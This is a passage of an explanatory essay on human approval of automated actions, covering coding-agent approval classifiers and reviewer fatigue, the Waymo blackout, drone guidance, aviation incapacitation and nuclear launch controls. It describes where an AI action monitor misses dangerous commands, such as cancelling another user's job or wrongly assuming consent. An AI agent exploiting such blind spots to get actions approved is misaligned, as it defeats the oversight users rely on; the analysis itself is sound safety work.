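An 89% catch rate and a 30% catch rate can both be right because the commands differed. If a command is dangerous whoever runs it, the classifier can recognise the danger from the command's text. But cancelling a job is harmful only if the job belongs to someone else, and the classifier can't check that because, to prevent manipulation, Anthropic doesn't show it the results of the agent's earlier commands. Anthropic had found a similar weakness in its own tests, where in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

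Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Anthropic's published figures to the workload. Their test used artificial tasks and a single AI model. Another AI model judged whether each change was authorised, and its judgements matched a human checker's in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study did not arise from the testers' work, so a classifier that compares each action with the user's instructions may have caught them more easily.

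Nobody has tested human approvers on the borderline cases. Users might do well on them, since they know which jobs are theirs, or they might approve a plausible name without reading to the end. A catch rate measured on one kind of request doesn't show how well a person or a program would do on another.

### When more requests make approval less safe

If approvers get worse with every request, a system that asks more often may be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a program that gives each action proposed by a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score go ahead, and a person reviews the rest. In the model, the person catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, a set number of reviews. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of a catch by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

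When the program sends the person very little, dangerous actions with low scores go ahead unseen. As it sends more, the person catches more of them. Past a certain point, though, the extra requests tire the person so much that the additional misses outnumber the additional catches. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, with these results:

| Reviews before the person tires | Safest share of actions to send | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if the person reviews everything |
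|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The turning point exists because each request sent to the person makes them less likely to catch later dangerous ones. Suppose their catch rate has fallen to 60% and ten dangerous requests are still to come. Sending one more request now lowers the catch rate for each of those ten by 2 points, which adds 0.2 expected misses. It also prevents 0.6 expected misses if the request is dangerous, and none if it is safe. The request is therefore worth sending only if the chance that it is dangerous is more than one in three.

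This is a simulation, and nobody fitted its fatigue curve to real reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the rise in danger follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The percentages are also high because the program scored these difficult actions poorly. Still, the model shows that a designer can't assume more requests mean more safety. A particular team could find out whether they do by measuring how its catch rate changes with the number of requests.

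In a rough measurement, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands at the start, and their catch rate fell as requests accumulated. Even if they had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have missed most of the dangerous commands. Sending such approvers fewer requests would help a great deal only if it also led them to read each request differently, as a person who gets five requests a day might.

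Using the model also requires someone to decide which actions are dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. It labeled 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Human reviewers might agree more closely, but a company has to settle such disagreements before it can measure how often its approvers catch dangerous actions.

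### Combining people and machines

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as approval does.

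This is probably because people are poor at telling when to follow the AI. In many of these experiments, people saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision, so those who distrusted correct advice could make the result worse.

An approval gate can avoid that loss. If an action goes ahead only when both the classifier and the person allow it, a careless person can't let through an action the classifier blocked, so the pair will catch at least as many dangerous actions as the classifier alone. The person can still add delays and reject safe actions. The protection disappears if the person is allowed to overrule the classifier and its presence makes them less careful.

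### Two catch rates in the value formula

In the cooling plant example, a system acting alone averages 4 per proposal. If an approver is always present and we deduct nothing for consulting them, the average is 9(1 − r) − 5(1 − q), where q is the approver's catch rate and r is their rate of wrong refusals.

Anthropic's study gives q = 0.136 for people and q = 0.89 for the classifier, but it doesn't give r for either. Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests, which approximates r for people because nearly all requests are harmless. For the classifier, the earlier post gives 0.4%. The stress test by Ji and colleagues gives q = 0.19 and r = 0.198 for auto mode on borderline requests.

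| Approver | Average value |
|---|---|
| None | 4.00 |
| Anthropic's testers | 4.41 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 3.98 |
| Classifier on the same commands | 8.41 |
| Auto mode on borderline requests | 3.17 |

The testers score 0.41 more per proposal than having no approver. Subtracting 0.5 for delay, the figure used earlier for the engineer, would more than cancel that gain. After 50 requests, the testers do slightly worse than no approver even if nothing is subtracted for delay. The classifier comes close to the perfect engineer's 9 on obvious dangers but does harm on borderline ones, where it refuses too many good proposals and catches too few bad ones. The plant's numbers are invented and these catch rates come from software commands, so the order of the rows is more informative than the values.

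The ranking also depends on the stakes. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would catch six more dangerous commands in 1,053 but refuse about 3% of the good ones. The added approval isn't worthwhile at a loss of 50 per bad action. Leaving out delay, it becomes worthwhile at a loss of about 470, or at a much lower loss if the person reads more carefully than the testers did. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

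## What happens when many requests arrive at once

Even a careful approver can't help if the machine can't reach them. Engineers call a setup in which the machine, the communication link and the person must all work a series system. If the three fail independently, their availabilities multiply. Suppose the machine is available 99.9% of the time, the link 99.5% and the person 99%. The whole system is then available 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 98.4% of the time. It would be out of action for about 140 hours a year, compared with about 9 for the machine alone.

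The person accounts for most of that downtime. Making the machine perfect would save fewer than 9 of the 140 hours, while a second person who covered every absence would save about 87. Engineers might spend years raising a machine's availability from 99% to 99.9%, but requiring approval from someone who is away 1% of the time would bring the system's availability back down to about 99%.

The calculation underestimates the reliability of a system that rarely needs the person, because an absence has no effect until a request arrives. But it overestimates reliability if requests arrive mainly in emergencies, when people are busy and links are most likely to fail.

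### Why multiplying is too optimistic

Suppose a fleet makes 100 requests in an ordinary hour and 99% of them get a prompt answer. One hour in 1,000 is an emergency, in which the fleet makes 2,000 requests and only 40% get a prompt answer. The rate of prompt answers is 98.9% averaged over hours but 97.8% averaged over requests, so the failure rate is about twice as high when measured by request. More than half of the failed requests occur in the emergency hour. This is why the formula for the cooling plant defines availability as a share of requests and not of hours on duty.

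In a common-cause failure, one event disables several things at once. A power cut can turn off traffic lights, making intersections harder for a robotaxi to handle. It can also shut down the phone masts that connect the car to its remote staff and congest the roads that a recovery crew would use to reach it.

Overlapping failures can raise a series system's average availability, because an hour in which the link and the person both fail is still only one hour of downtime. But the failures are concentrated. If 1,000 cars each worked 98.4% of the time and failed independently, about 16 would be out of action at any moment, scattered around the city. A common cause could stop hundreds of them in the same district.

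### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire helped cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator in a filing that the car then waits until someone answers.

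Those crossings required a human by the removal test. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars settle most questions before anyone replies. That can still be true, because unlit traffic signals prompt only some of the questions, but it gives little idea of what happens in a blackout.

Some signals had failed by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed down, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

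The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Between noon and 11 pm, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. According to Waymo's filing, 829 cars were in the area, so they averaged nearly two of these stops each. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both misreport the number of stops as more than 1,500 robotaxis.

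Some of the stops happened away from dark signals. The regulator counts any stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help, and Waymo says its total may include cars held up by ordinary traffic. If every stop had been at a dark signal, at most about 23% of the crossings would have involved a stop. The true share is lower, but nobody outside the company can calculate it. Waymo also hasn't published how long the stops lasted.

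More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car, though in some cases it was already parked out of the way. A Waymo spokesman told KQED there were 62 retrievals, while SFCTA gives at least 63. The city's transport agency estimated "as many as 64" by taking 4% of the stops. The "over 96%" in Waymo's filing leaves at most 63 retrievals, which is consistent with either of the lower figures.

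*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, gives the fullest account of the city's side. Calls to 911 were about 40% above the daily average, and calls to the fire department were up 58%. Most were unrelated to robotaxis, but dispatchers also had to call Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, and the agency estimates that most of that time was on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

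Fire department records describe three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way:

- At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a car so that more crews could get in.
- A stopped car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. The city had sent Waymo a message to avoid the area at 5:32 pm, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold.

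Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the Grant Avenue car at 5:46 pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). She replied at 8:24 pm that her teams had cleared all the locations before 7 pm.

City records show 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. In seven incidents, a Waymo car blocked a bus or other city transit vehicle, and one of those transit vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks the records miss many cases because staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. It also admits that it is hard to separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the blackout.

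It is unclear whether the link also failed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that 5G mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo doesn't mention this in its filing and blames the volume of requests. This matters because extra assistants can shorten a queue but can't help a car with no signal.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The city's records at least partly support him. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had called the same hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response, so Waymo had six months' warning that people might not be able to reach it in a crisis.

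### How the queue grows

A formula shows why a service can keep up with requests for hours and then slow down sharply. Let N be the number of cars, m the number of assistants, S the average time an assistant spends on a request, and Z the average time a car drives between getting an answer and making its next request. Let R be the average time from a request to its answer.

Each car makes one request every Z + R minutes, so the fleet makes N/(Z + R) requests a minute. The assistants can answer at most m/S a minute. Over a long period the fleet can't receive more answers than the assistants can give, so N/(Z + R) ≤ m/S, which rearranges to R ≥ NS/m − Z. An answer also takes at least as long as the assistant's own work, so

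R ≥ max(S, NS/m − Z).

Take an invented fleet of 1,000 cars with 70 assistants who need half a minute per request:

| Driving time between requests | Shortest possible average wait | Fewest cars waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 24 |
| 5 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 300 |
| 2 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 720 |

The minimum wait stays at half a minute until the driving time falls to about 6.6 minutes. Below that, each minute cut from the driving time adds a minute to the minimum wait. A manager who watched only the waiting time would see little sign of trouble until the assistants were close to their limit. Waymo's afternoon looks similar, with hours of normal service before answers slowed, although the company hasn't published the numbers to confirm this.

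An emergency can also make each request harder. If assistants needed a minute to judge a crowded junction with no working lights, the shortest possible wait at two minutes of driving would rise from 5.1 to 12.3 minutes.

Real waits are longer than the formula's minimum because requests sometimes bunch together by chance, which the formula ignores. *Reverse to Advance (2026)*, a paper on training robots with occasional human help, estimates that one operator overseeing ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". An operator who is idle most of the day can still get alerts from all ten robots at once.

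Researchers who study drone fleets often use a simpler ratio called fan-out, the time between a drone's requests divided by the time needed to handle one. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a control system for inspection drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control required about 38 seconds, including 5 to grasp the situation. If every request took that long, one pilot could serve about seven drones, but only if the requests were perfectly spaced and the pilot never paused.

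Outsiders can't do the same calculation for Waymo because the company won't disclose how often its cars ask for help, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If all the cars were on the road and each request took half a minute, waits would start to grow once each car asked for help more than about once every 21 minutes.

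The number of people who could answer a particular question is also smaller than 70, because each request goes only to an assistant trained and certified for that kind of request, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey. The assistants on duty serve every city where the company operates, so a surge in San Francisco could slow answers in Phoenix. On the other hand, a car that resolves its own question frees an assistant, which the formula doesn't account for.

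### Would more staff solve it?

A company could shorten the wait by hiring more assistants. To keep the minimum wait at half a minute, the invented fleet would need at least 25 assistants when cars drive for 20 minutes between requests, 91 when they drive for 5, and 200 when they drive for 2. If the company kept 200 on duty for the worst case, it would have 130 more than it has now, and they would be busy about 12% of the time on an ordinary day.

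Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for leave, so 130 extra posts would require 650 more people. At an assumed $50,000 each, they would cost $32.5 million a year. If the fleet gave as many rides per car as Waymo's does, that would come to nearly $5 a ride. This is much cheaper than putting a driver in every car, but it is a lot to pay for staff who would be needed mainly during disasters.

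A large fleet normally needs fewer assistants per car because its requests average out. With 20 minutes of driving between requests, about 24 of the 1,000 cars need help at any moment, and the number would rarely exceed 40 by chance. But if a blackout caused 300 cars to request help at once, 40 assistants would take four minutes to answer them all.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches (2019)* uses queueing theory to calculate how many remote operators a robotaxi fleet would need so that demand exceeded their number only 0.1% of the time. It finds that fewer than one operator per car could be enough. The calculation scales the staff to the size of a batch of requests, so its usefulness depends on whether planners have guessed the size of the largest batch correctly. A company whose records cover only small outages has little evidence on which to base that guess.

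Cutting staff can also lengthen waits more than expected. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations (2023)*, a simulated haulage company with 0.6 remote drivers per truck completed all its trips, with average waits of no more than 4 to 10 minutes. With 0.5 per truck, the average wait could approach 20 minutes. Remote driving takes far more of a person's time than answering a question, so these ratios don't apply to robotaxis.

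A cheaper option is to train other employees as a reserve and call them in when needed. This could have worked in San Francisco, since about five hours passed between the first dark traffic signals and the surge in requests. It would work less well after an earthquake, which gives no warning and might keep the reserve from getting to work. Waymo can move work among its four remote-assistance sites if one goes down, which protects against losing staff but does little about a surge in demand.

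In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman says regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. His proposal seems the better starting point, because a test would show how many people a company needs and whether its cars could contact them.

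### Asking fewer questions

Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars request confirmation less often. It says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and that they worked well in smaller outages. That is plausible, since a small outage affects few cars, and a short wait at a junction is worth accepting to avoid a collision. But delays grow with the number of cars that a single event can affect, and Waymo had kept the checks while its fleet grew.

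Waymo staff can now mark a district as blacked out, and cars there treat this as evidence that a dark signal has failed. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told San Francisco's supervisors that these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents but would not give numbers.

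Marking a district replaces hundreds of separate confirmations with a single human decision, which removes most of the queue. But one mistake could then affect every car in the district, and no assistant would be looking at each junction. The remedy also covers only a type of request that Waymo knows to expect. An earthquake could prompt many others, about rubble, broken roads or people directing traffic by hand.

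Robots could also consider the length of the queue before asking for help. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction (2018)* models a team of robots that share one operator and decide for themselves whether a problem is worth an interruption. Usually, every robot that joins the queue stays until the operator gets to it, so the queue can grow without limit. Letting robots decline to join prevents that, provided they can tell which problems they can safely handle alone.

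A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave operators of driverless cars until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The longest call during the blackout lasted more than 100 times as long. Even when crews reach someone, San Francisco's deputy fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle, so firefighters have to do it.

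Three days after that deadline, Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock in San Francisco, when more than 100,000 people came to see the Fourth of July fireworks. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie wrote to the state citing reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff "did not work as designed". A backlog of requests may not have caused the problem this time. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a series of incidents in the city in which cars stalled or ran out of battery, and remote assistants cannot recharge a car. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

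On 14 August the state nevertheless allowed Waymo to expand to more of California. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that officials had asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the December blackout. The commission's staff replied that whether the cars could operate safely on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. Their approval is therefore little evidence of whether Waymo could handle another surge.

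### When an enemy attacks the link

In war, the other side may cut the link on purpose. Many of the small attack drones used in Ukraine send video to a pilot and receive steering commands by radio. A jammer that drowns out either signal stops the pilot from flying the drone. Troops often place jammers on or near the things they want to protect, and a drone flying low can also lose its signal behind hills or buildings. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few seconds before the drone reaches its target, when the pilot needs it most.

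One answer is to protect the link. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, but the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Another is to rely on the link for less of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target while the signal still works, and software tracks it with the camera for the final stretch.

Software that needs no link in the final stretch might raise the hit rate even if it is less accurate than the pilot, because the pilot needs the link to survive all the way to the target. Suppose the link survives the approach 90% of the time and the final stretch 30% of the time, and a pilot with a working link hits 80% of targets. The overall hit rate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22%. Software that took over for the final stretch and hit only 60% of targets would raise it to 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

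Those numbers are invented. Developers and officials have claimed large improvements in real hit rates, but their claims warrant caution because they often build or buy the drones. A fair comparison would also have to account for differences in pilots, weather, jamming and targets.

Terminal guidance still requires a person to choose the target, but it can take away the pilot's override. If a civilian approaches after the signal is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack, and the software might switch to the wrong vehicle. Without terminal guidance, a drone that loses its signal usually just misses. Drones controlled through a cable avoid this tradeoff because the pilot can see the target and abandon the attack until impact.

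## What the system should do when nobody answers

A drone that loses its pilot's signal may hover, fly home, fall or carry on towards the target, depending on how its designers built it. Every system that requires a human has a default on silence, which is what it does when it asks a person and gets no answer. Designers can choose this default without noticing. A programmer who makes an AI agent wait for approval with no time limit has chosen to make it stop, perhaps for good. If the program instead records an error and moves on, the programmer has chosen to let the agent act without permission.

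There are five main defaults:

| Default | Who controls what happens next | What typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The missing person, once they answer | The stopped system gets in the way, or the chance to act passes |
| Hold the present course | Whoever gave the last instruction | The instruction goes out of date |
| Take a limited safe action | The designers, who chose it beforehand | The action doesn't suit the actual situation |
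| Ask someone else | The substitute | The substitute is also absent, or knows less |
| Proceed after a deadline | The system that made the proposal | Silence counts as consent |

Stopping and holding course are easy to confuse because the system makes no new decision in either case. They are the same for a parked car, but holding course meant that Uber's test car in Tempe kept driving at nearly full speed.

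If the system passes an unanswered request to someone else, it still needs a default, because that person may not answer either. A deadline after which the system proceeds turns an approval gate into an override, because the action goes ahead unless the operator stops it. If a company sets a ten-minute deadline to prevent delays, requests that arrive while the approver is at lunch can go ahead without approval.

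### Safe states and the minimal risk condition

Stopping works well if it leaves the system in a safe state. Whether a state is safe depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. A stopped car is usually safe at the kerb but never on a railway crossing. Safety also depends on how long the stop lasts, since people stuck in a lift between floors may be fine for an hour but not for two days.

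In road automation, the equivalent is the minimal risk condition. SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces crash risk when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 3 system may rely on a person to take over at its limits, while a level 4 system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. A company that calls its cars level 4 is therefore claiming that they can do this even if nobody answers.

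In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says he thinks the standard lets companies make that claim too easily. He has pushed for four years to set minimum requirements for the minimal risk condition, so that some ways of stopping would not count. After the San Francisco blackout, he repeated his argument that a car waiting for remote assistance belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but is arguably level 3 if it simply pauses in an active traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not. He did not claim to know which description fitted Waymo's cars.

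Smith's comparison with a human driver sets a minimum standard that still allows a car to stop in the lane if its steering has failed. Such a car can't reach the kerb, so stopping where it is may be the best it can do, and a human driver with broken steering would do the same. The standard rules out stopping in the lane when the car is working properly and is only waiting for an answer.

Smith also speculates that the remote assistants may have answered and the cars rejected everything they suggested. None of the five defaults covers this case. Whether or not this happened, a designer has to decide what the system should do when a person replies and it can't accept the reply.

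### When a system has to keep going

Engineers call a system fail-safe if the failure of a part leaves it in a safe state. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. A dead-man's device applies the same principle to the driver by stopping the train if the driver lets go of a handle or fails to respond to a signal.

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a part fails. Designers usually achieve this with backups. An airliner has at least two engines, and a second pilot who can take over from the first.

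Lack of oxygen disabled both pilots of Helios Airways flight 522. On 14 August 2005 the Boeing 737 left Cyprus for Athens with 121 people on board and its cabin-pressure control wrongly set to manual. According to AAIASB's *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), the official Greek investigation, a horn sounded about five minutes after take-off to warn that the cabin air was getting thin. The captain mistook it for a different warning and radioed his airline about the cooling equipment. An engineer asked him to confirm that the pressure control was on automatic, but the captain asked about circuit breakers instead. Within minutes, neither pilot was able to respond.

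The autopilot and flight computer flew the aircraft along the planned route to Athens, where it passed over the airport at 34,000 feet and began circling. They could do this without a pilot, but the aircraft would not descend until a pilot selected a lower altitude, so by the removal test it needed a pilot to descend.

Two Greek fighter jets intercepted the airliner, and one of their pilots saw a figure slumped over the controls. During the tenth circuit, someone without an oxygen mask entered the cockpit and sat in the captain's seat. The left engine ran out of fuel about a minute later, roughly two and a half hours after the captain's last radio exchange. The aircraft crashed within 14 minutes, and everyone on board died.

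Holding course had kept the aircraft flying for more than two hours, but hardly anyone could use that time, because nobody on the ground could fly the aircraft and thin air had disabled almost everyone in it. If the aircraft had descended by itself to about 10,000 feet when the cabin pressure fell, the pilots would probably have stayed conscious or recovered. However, an automatic descent that is safe over the sea could fly an aircraft into a mountain elsewhere, so the system must also take the terrain into account.

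### An automatic landing in Colorado

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, chooses an airport, flies there and lands if it detects a loss of cabin pressure or an incapacitated pilot, or if a passenger presses a red button. Garmin says the system first did this from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025.

King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* gives the operator's account. A twin-engine King Air was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. Autoland engaged automatically, announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated and that it would land in 19 minutes, and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver.

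ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the US aviation regulator as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. But the two pilots on board were conscious and had put on their oxygen masks at once. They could have switched Autoland off at any time, and left it on because they faced cloud, ice and mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure.

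The flight is good evidence that the system can find a runway and land in difficult conditions, but not that it can recognise an incapacitated pilot, since falling cabin pressure triggered it and its announcement about the crew was wrong. The mistake did little harm because the pilots could still override the system. By default, Autoland lands unless someone intervenes. This suits an aircraft because its only safe state is on the ground and its fuel limits how long it can wait.

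### One pilot awake

Aircraft makers would like to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. The Dutch and German aerospace centres studied the idea for EASA, the European aviation regulator. Their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed a version in which the second pilot would be away for up to 150 minutes. If the pilot at the controls stopped responding, the autopilot would hold a safe course and an alarm would wake the second pilot.

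The system first has to detect that the operator can no longer respond. During cruise flight, a healthy pilot may do nothing for long stretches, so inactivity is weak evidence of incapacitation. In a 1971 simulation, the pilot in the next seat took about 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with a range of 30 seconds to 4 minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of impairment. A flight attendant who checked every 15 minutes would discover the problem seven or eight minutes late on average, and cargo flights have no attendants.

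A regular prompt that the pilot had to acknowledge would work more like a train's dead-man's device. It would have to come often enough to be useful without distracting the pilot or raising false alarms. Drowsiness may be the most common problem it would detect. In the project's simulator tests, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off.

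The sleeping pilot is also a poor substitute at first, because grogginess can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes after waking. The aircraft might therefore have to operate without a pilot's help for as long as a nuclear plant does without its operators under the thirty-minute rule. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask.

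Even a wide-awake pilot has nobody to check their decisions when flying alone. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that the arrangement is as safe as two pilots at the controls. They did not find that it is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, and some of the simulator experiments had few participants. EASA does not have to accept the study's conclusions, but AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the regulator has paused work on the rules until cockpit technology can match the safety of a second pilot.

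### When the pilot is the danger

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The cockpit door was designed to let help in if the pilot inside had fainted. A crew member outside could enter an emergency code, and after a short delay the door would open unless someone inside refused. The design relied on a conscious pilot refusing entry only to an attacker.

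In 2006 Boeing patented an autopilot that the pilots, sensors on the aircraft or a government agency using a radio link could activate during a hijacking. The aircraft would then fly to a chosen airport and land, and nobody on board could regain control. There is no good evidence that any airline has installed one.

The proposal reverses the usual argument for requiring a human. The value formula for the cooling plant covered an approver who makes mistakes, but not one who wants the worst outcome. An approver trying to wreck the plant would accept every bad action and refuse every good one, which would lower the average value from 4, with no approver, to −5.

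Still, hijackings are rare, and a system that nobody can switch off would also have to act correctly whenever it engaged without one. The King Air's pilots could have taken over if Autoland had headed for the wrong runway. An uninterruptible autopilot would remove that protection, and anyone able to activate it, including a hacker who got into the radio link, could take control of an airliner without boarding it.

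### Always and never

A nuclear missile can sit in its silo for years, so doing nothing is physically safe. But the people who are supposed to order a launch may be silent because an enemy has just killed them. If the missiles can never fire without them, an enemy has a reason to attack these people first.

Nuclear weapons should always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers explain that many measures that help achieve one of these aims make the other harder to achieve. They add a third aim, strict civilian control.

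Coded locks on nuclear weapons put preventing unauthorised use ahead of ensuring that the weapon fires when ordered. The American version, the permissive action link, is built into the weapon and opens only with a code held by higher authority. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, first to weapons stationed in Europe. Without the code, neither thieves nor the soldiers guarding a locked weapon can set it off. If no code arrives, the weapon stays locked, so the default on silence is to stop.

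How well a lock protects civilian control depends on who has the codes. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian military establishments held all the codes needed to order a full strategic attack. He disputed the common belief that their forces could not launch without codes from their presidents.

A two-person rule also favours "never". Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and a launch takes two officers who turn their keys together, with the switches too far apart for one person to reach both. This stops one officer from launching a missile alone, but it also makes the system less available. If each officer is available 99% of the time and their absences are independent, both are available only about 98% of the time. An airliner can be flown by either of its two pilots, so under the same assumptions at least one is available 99.99% of the time, although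 one pilot can also crash the aircraft.

### Giving the order in advance

Neither the locks nor the two-person rule covers what to do if the president is dead. One solution is for the president to delegate the authority beforehand. In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held some such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of it in 1976, and the public doesn't know whether any remains.

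Delegation is cheap, and it works even if every communication line fails. It also formally keeps the decision with the president, who has given the order early and can take back control if contact returns. But a coded lock would defeat the purpose, because the commander must be able to act when nobody is left to send a code. Commanders with this authority therefore need everything required to issue a valid order, which means they could also make an unauthorised one look genuine. The arrangement relies on their honesty and restraint. General Curtis LeMay, who headed the US bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground.

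Instructions written in advance can also be crude, missing distinctions that a person deciding at the time would probably make. One American plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China in some circumstances if the president had been killed or could not be found. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan so that the response could be limited to one of the two countries and a conventional attack would not lead to a nuclear response.

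Feaver and Geers think the case for delegation is much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles for shooting down bombers. These had little time to work and would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada, so a mistaken launch would have been less likely to start a wider war. The timing of delegation also matters. Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states endanger stability when they delegate the ability to launch to lower commanders early in a crisis.

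Britain handles the problem with sealed letters. Each new prime minister writes one by hand to the commanders of the missile submarines, who open it only if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter may tell them to retaliate, hold fire, join an ally or use their own judgement. Because the prime minister decides in advance, an enemy can't prevent the decision by attacking first. The enemy also can't tell whether the submarines would fire back.

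### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system for the same purpose. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, could order a nuclear counterattack after the leadership had died. Blair worked out how it functioned from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed important details.

1. In a crisis, the military's general staff would send a message to a special radio station. It contained part of the codes for unlocking the missiles and allowed the station to act independently.
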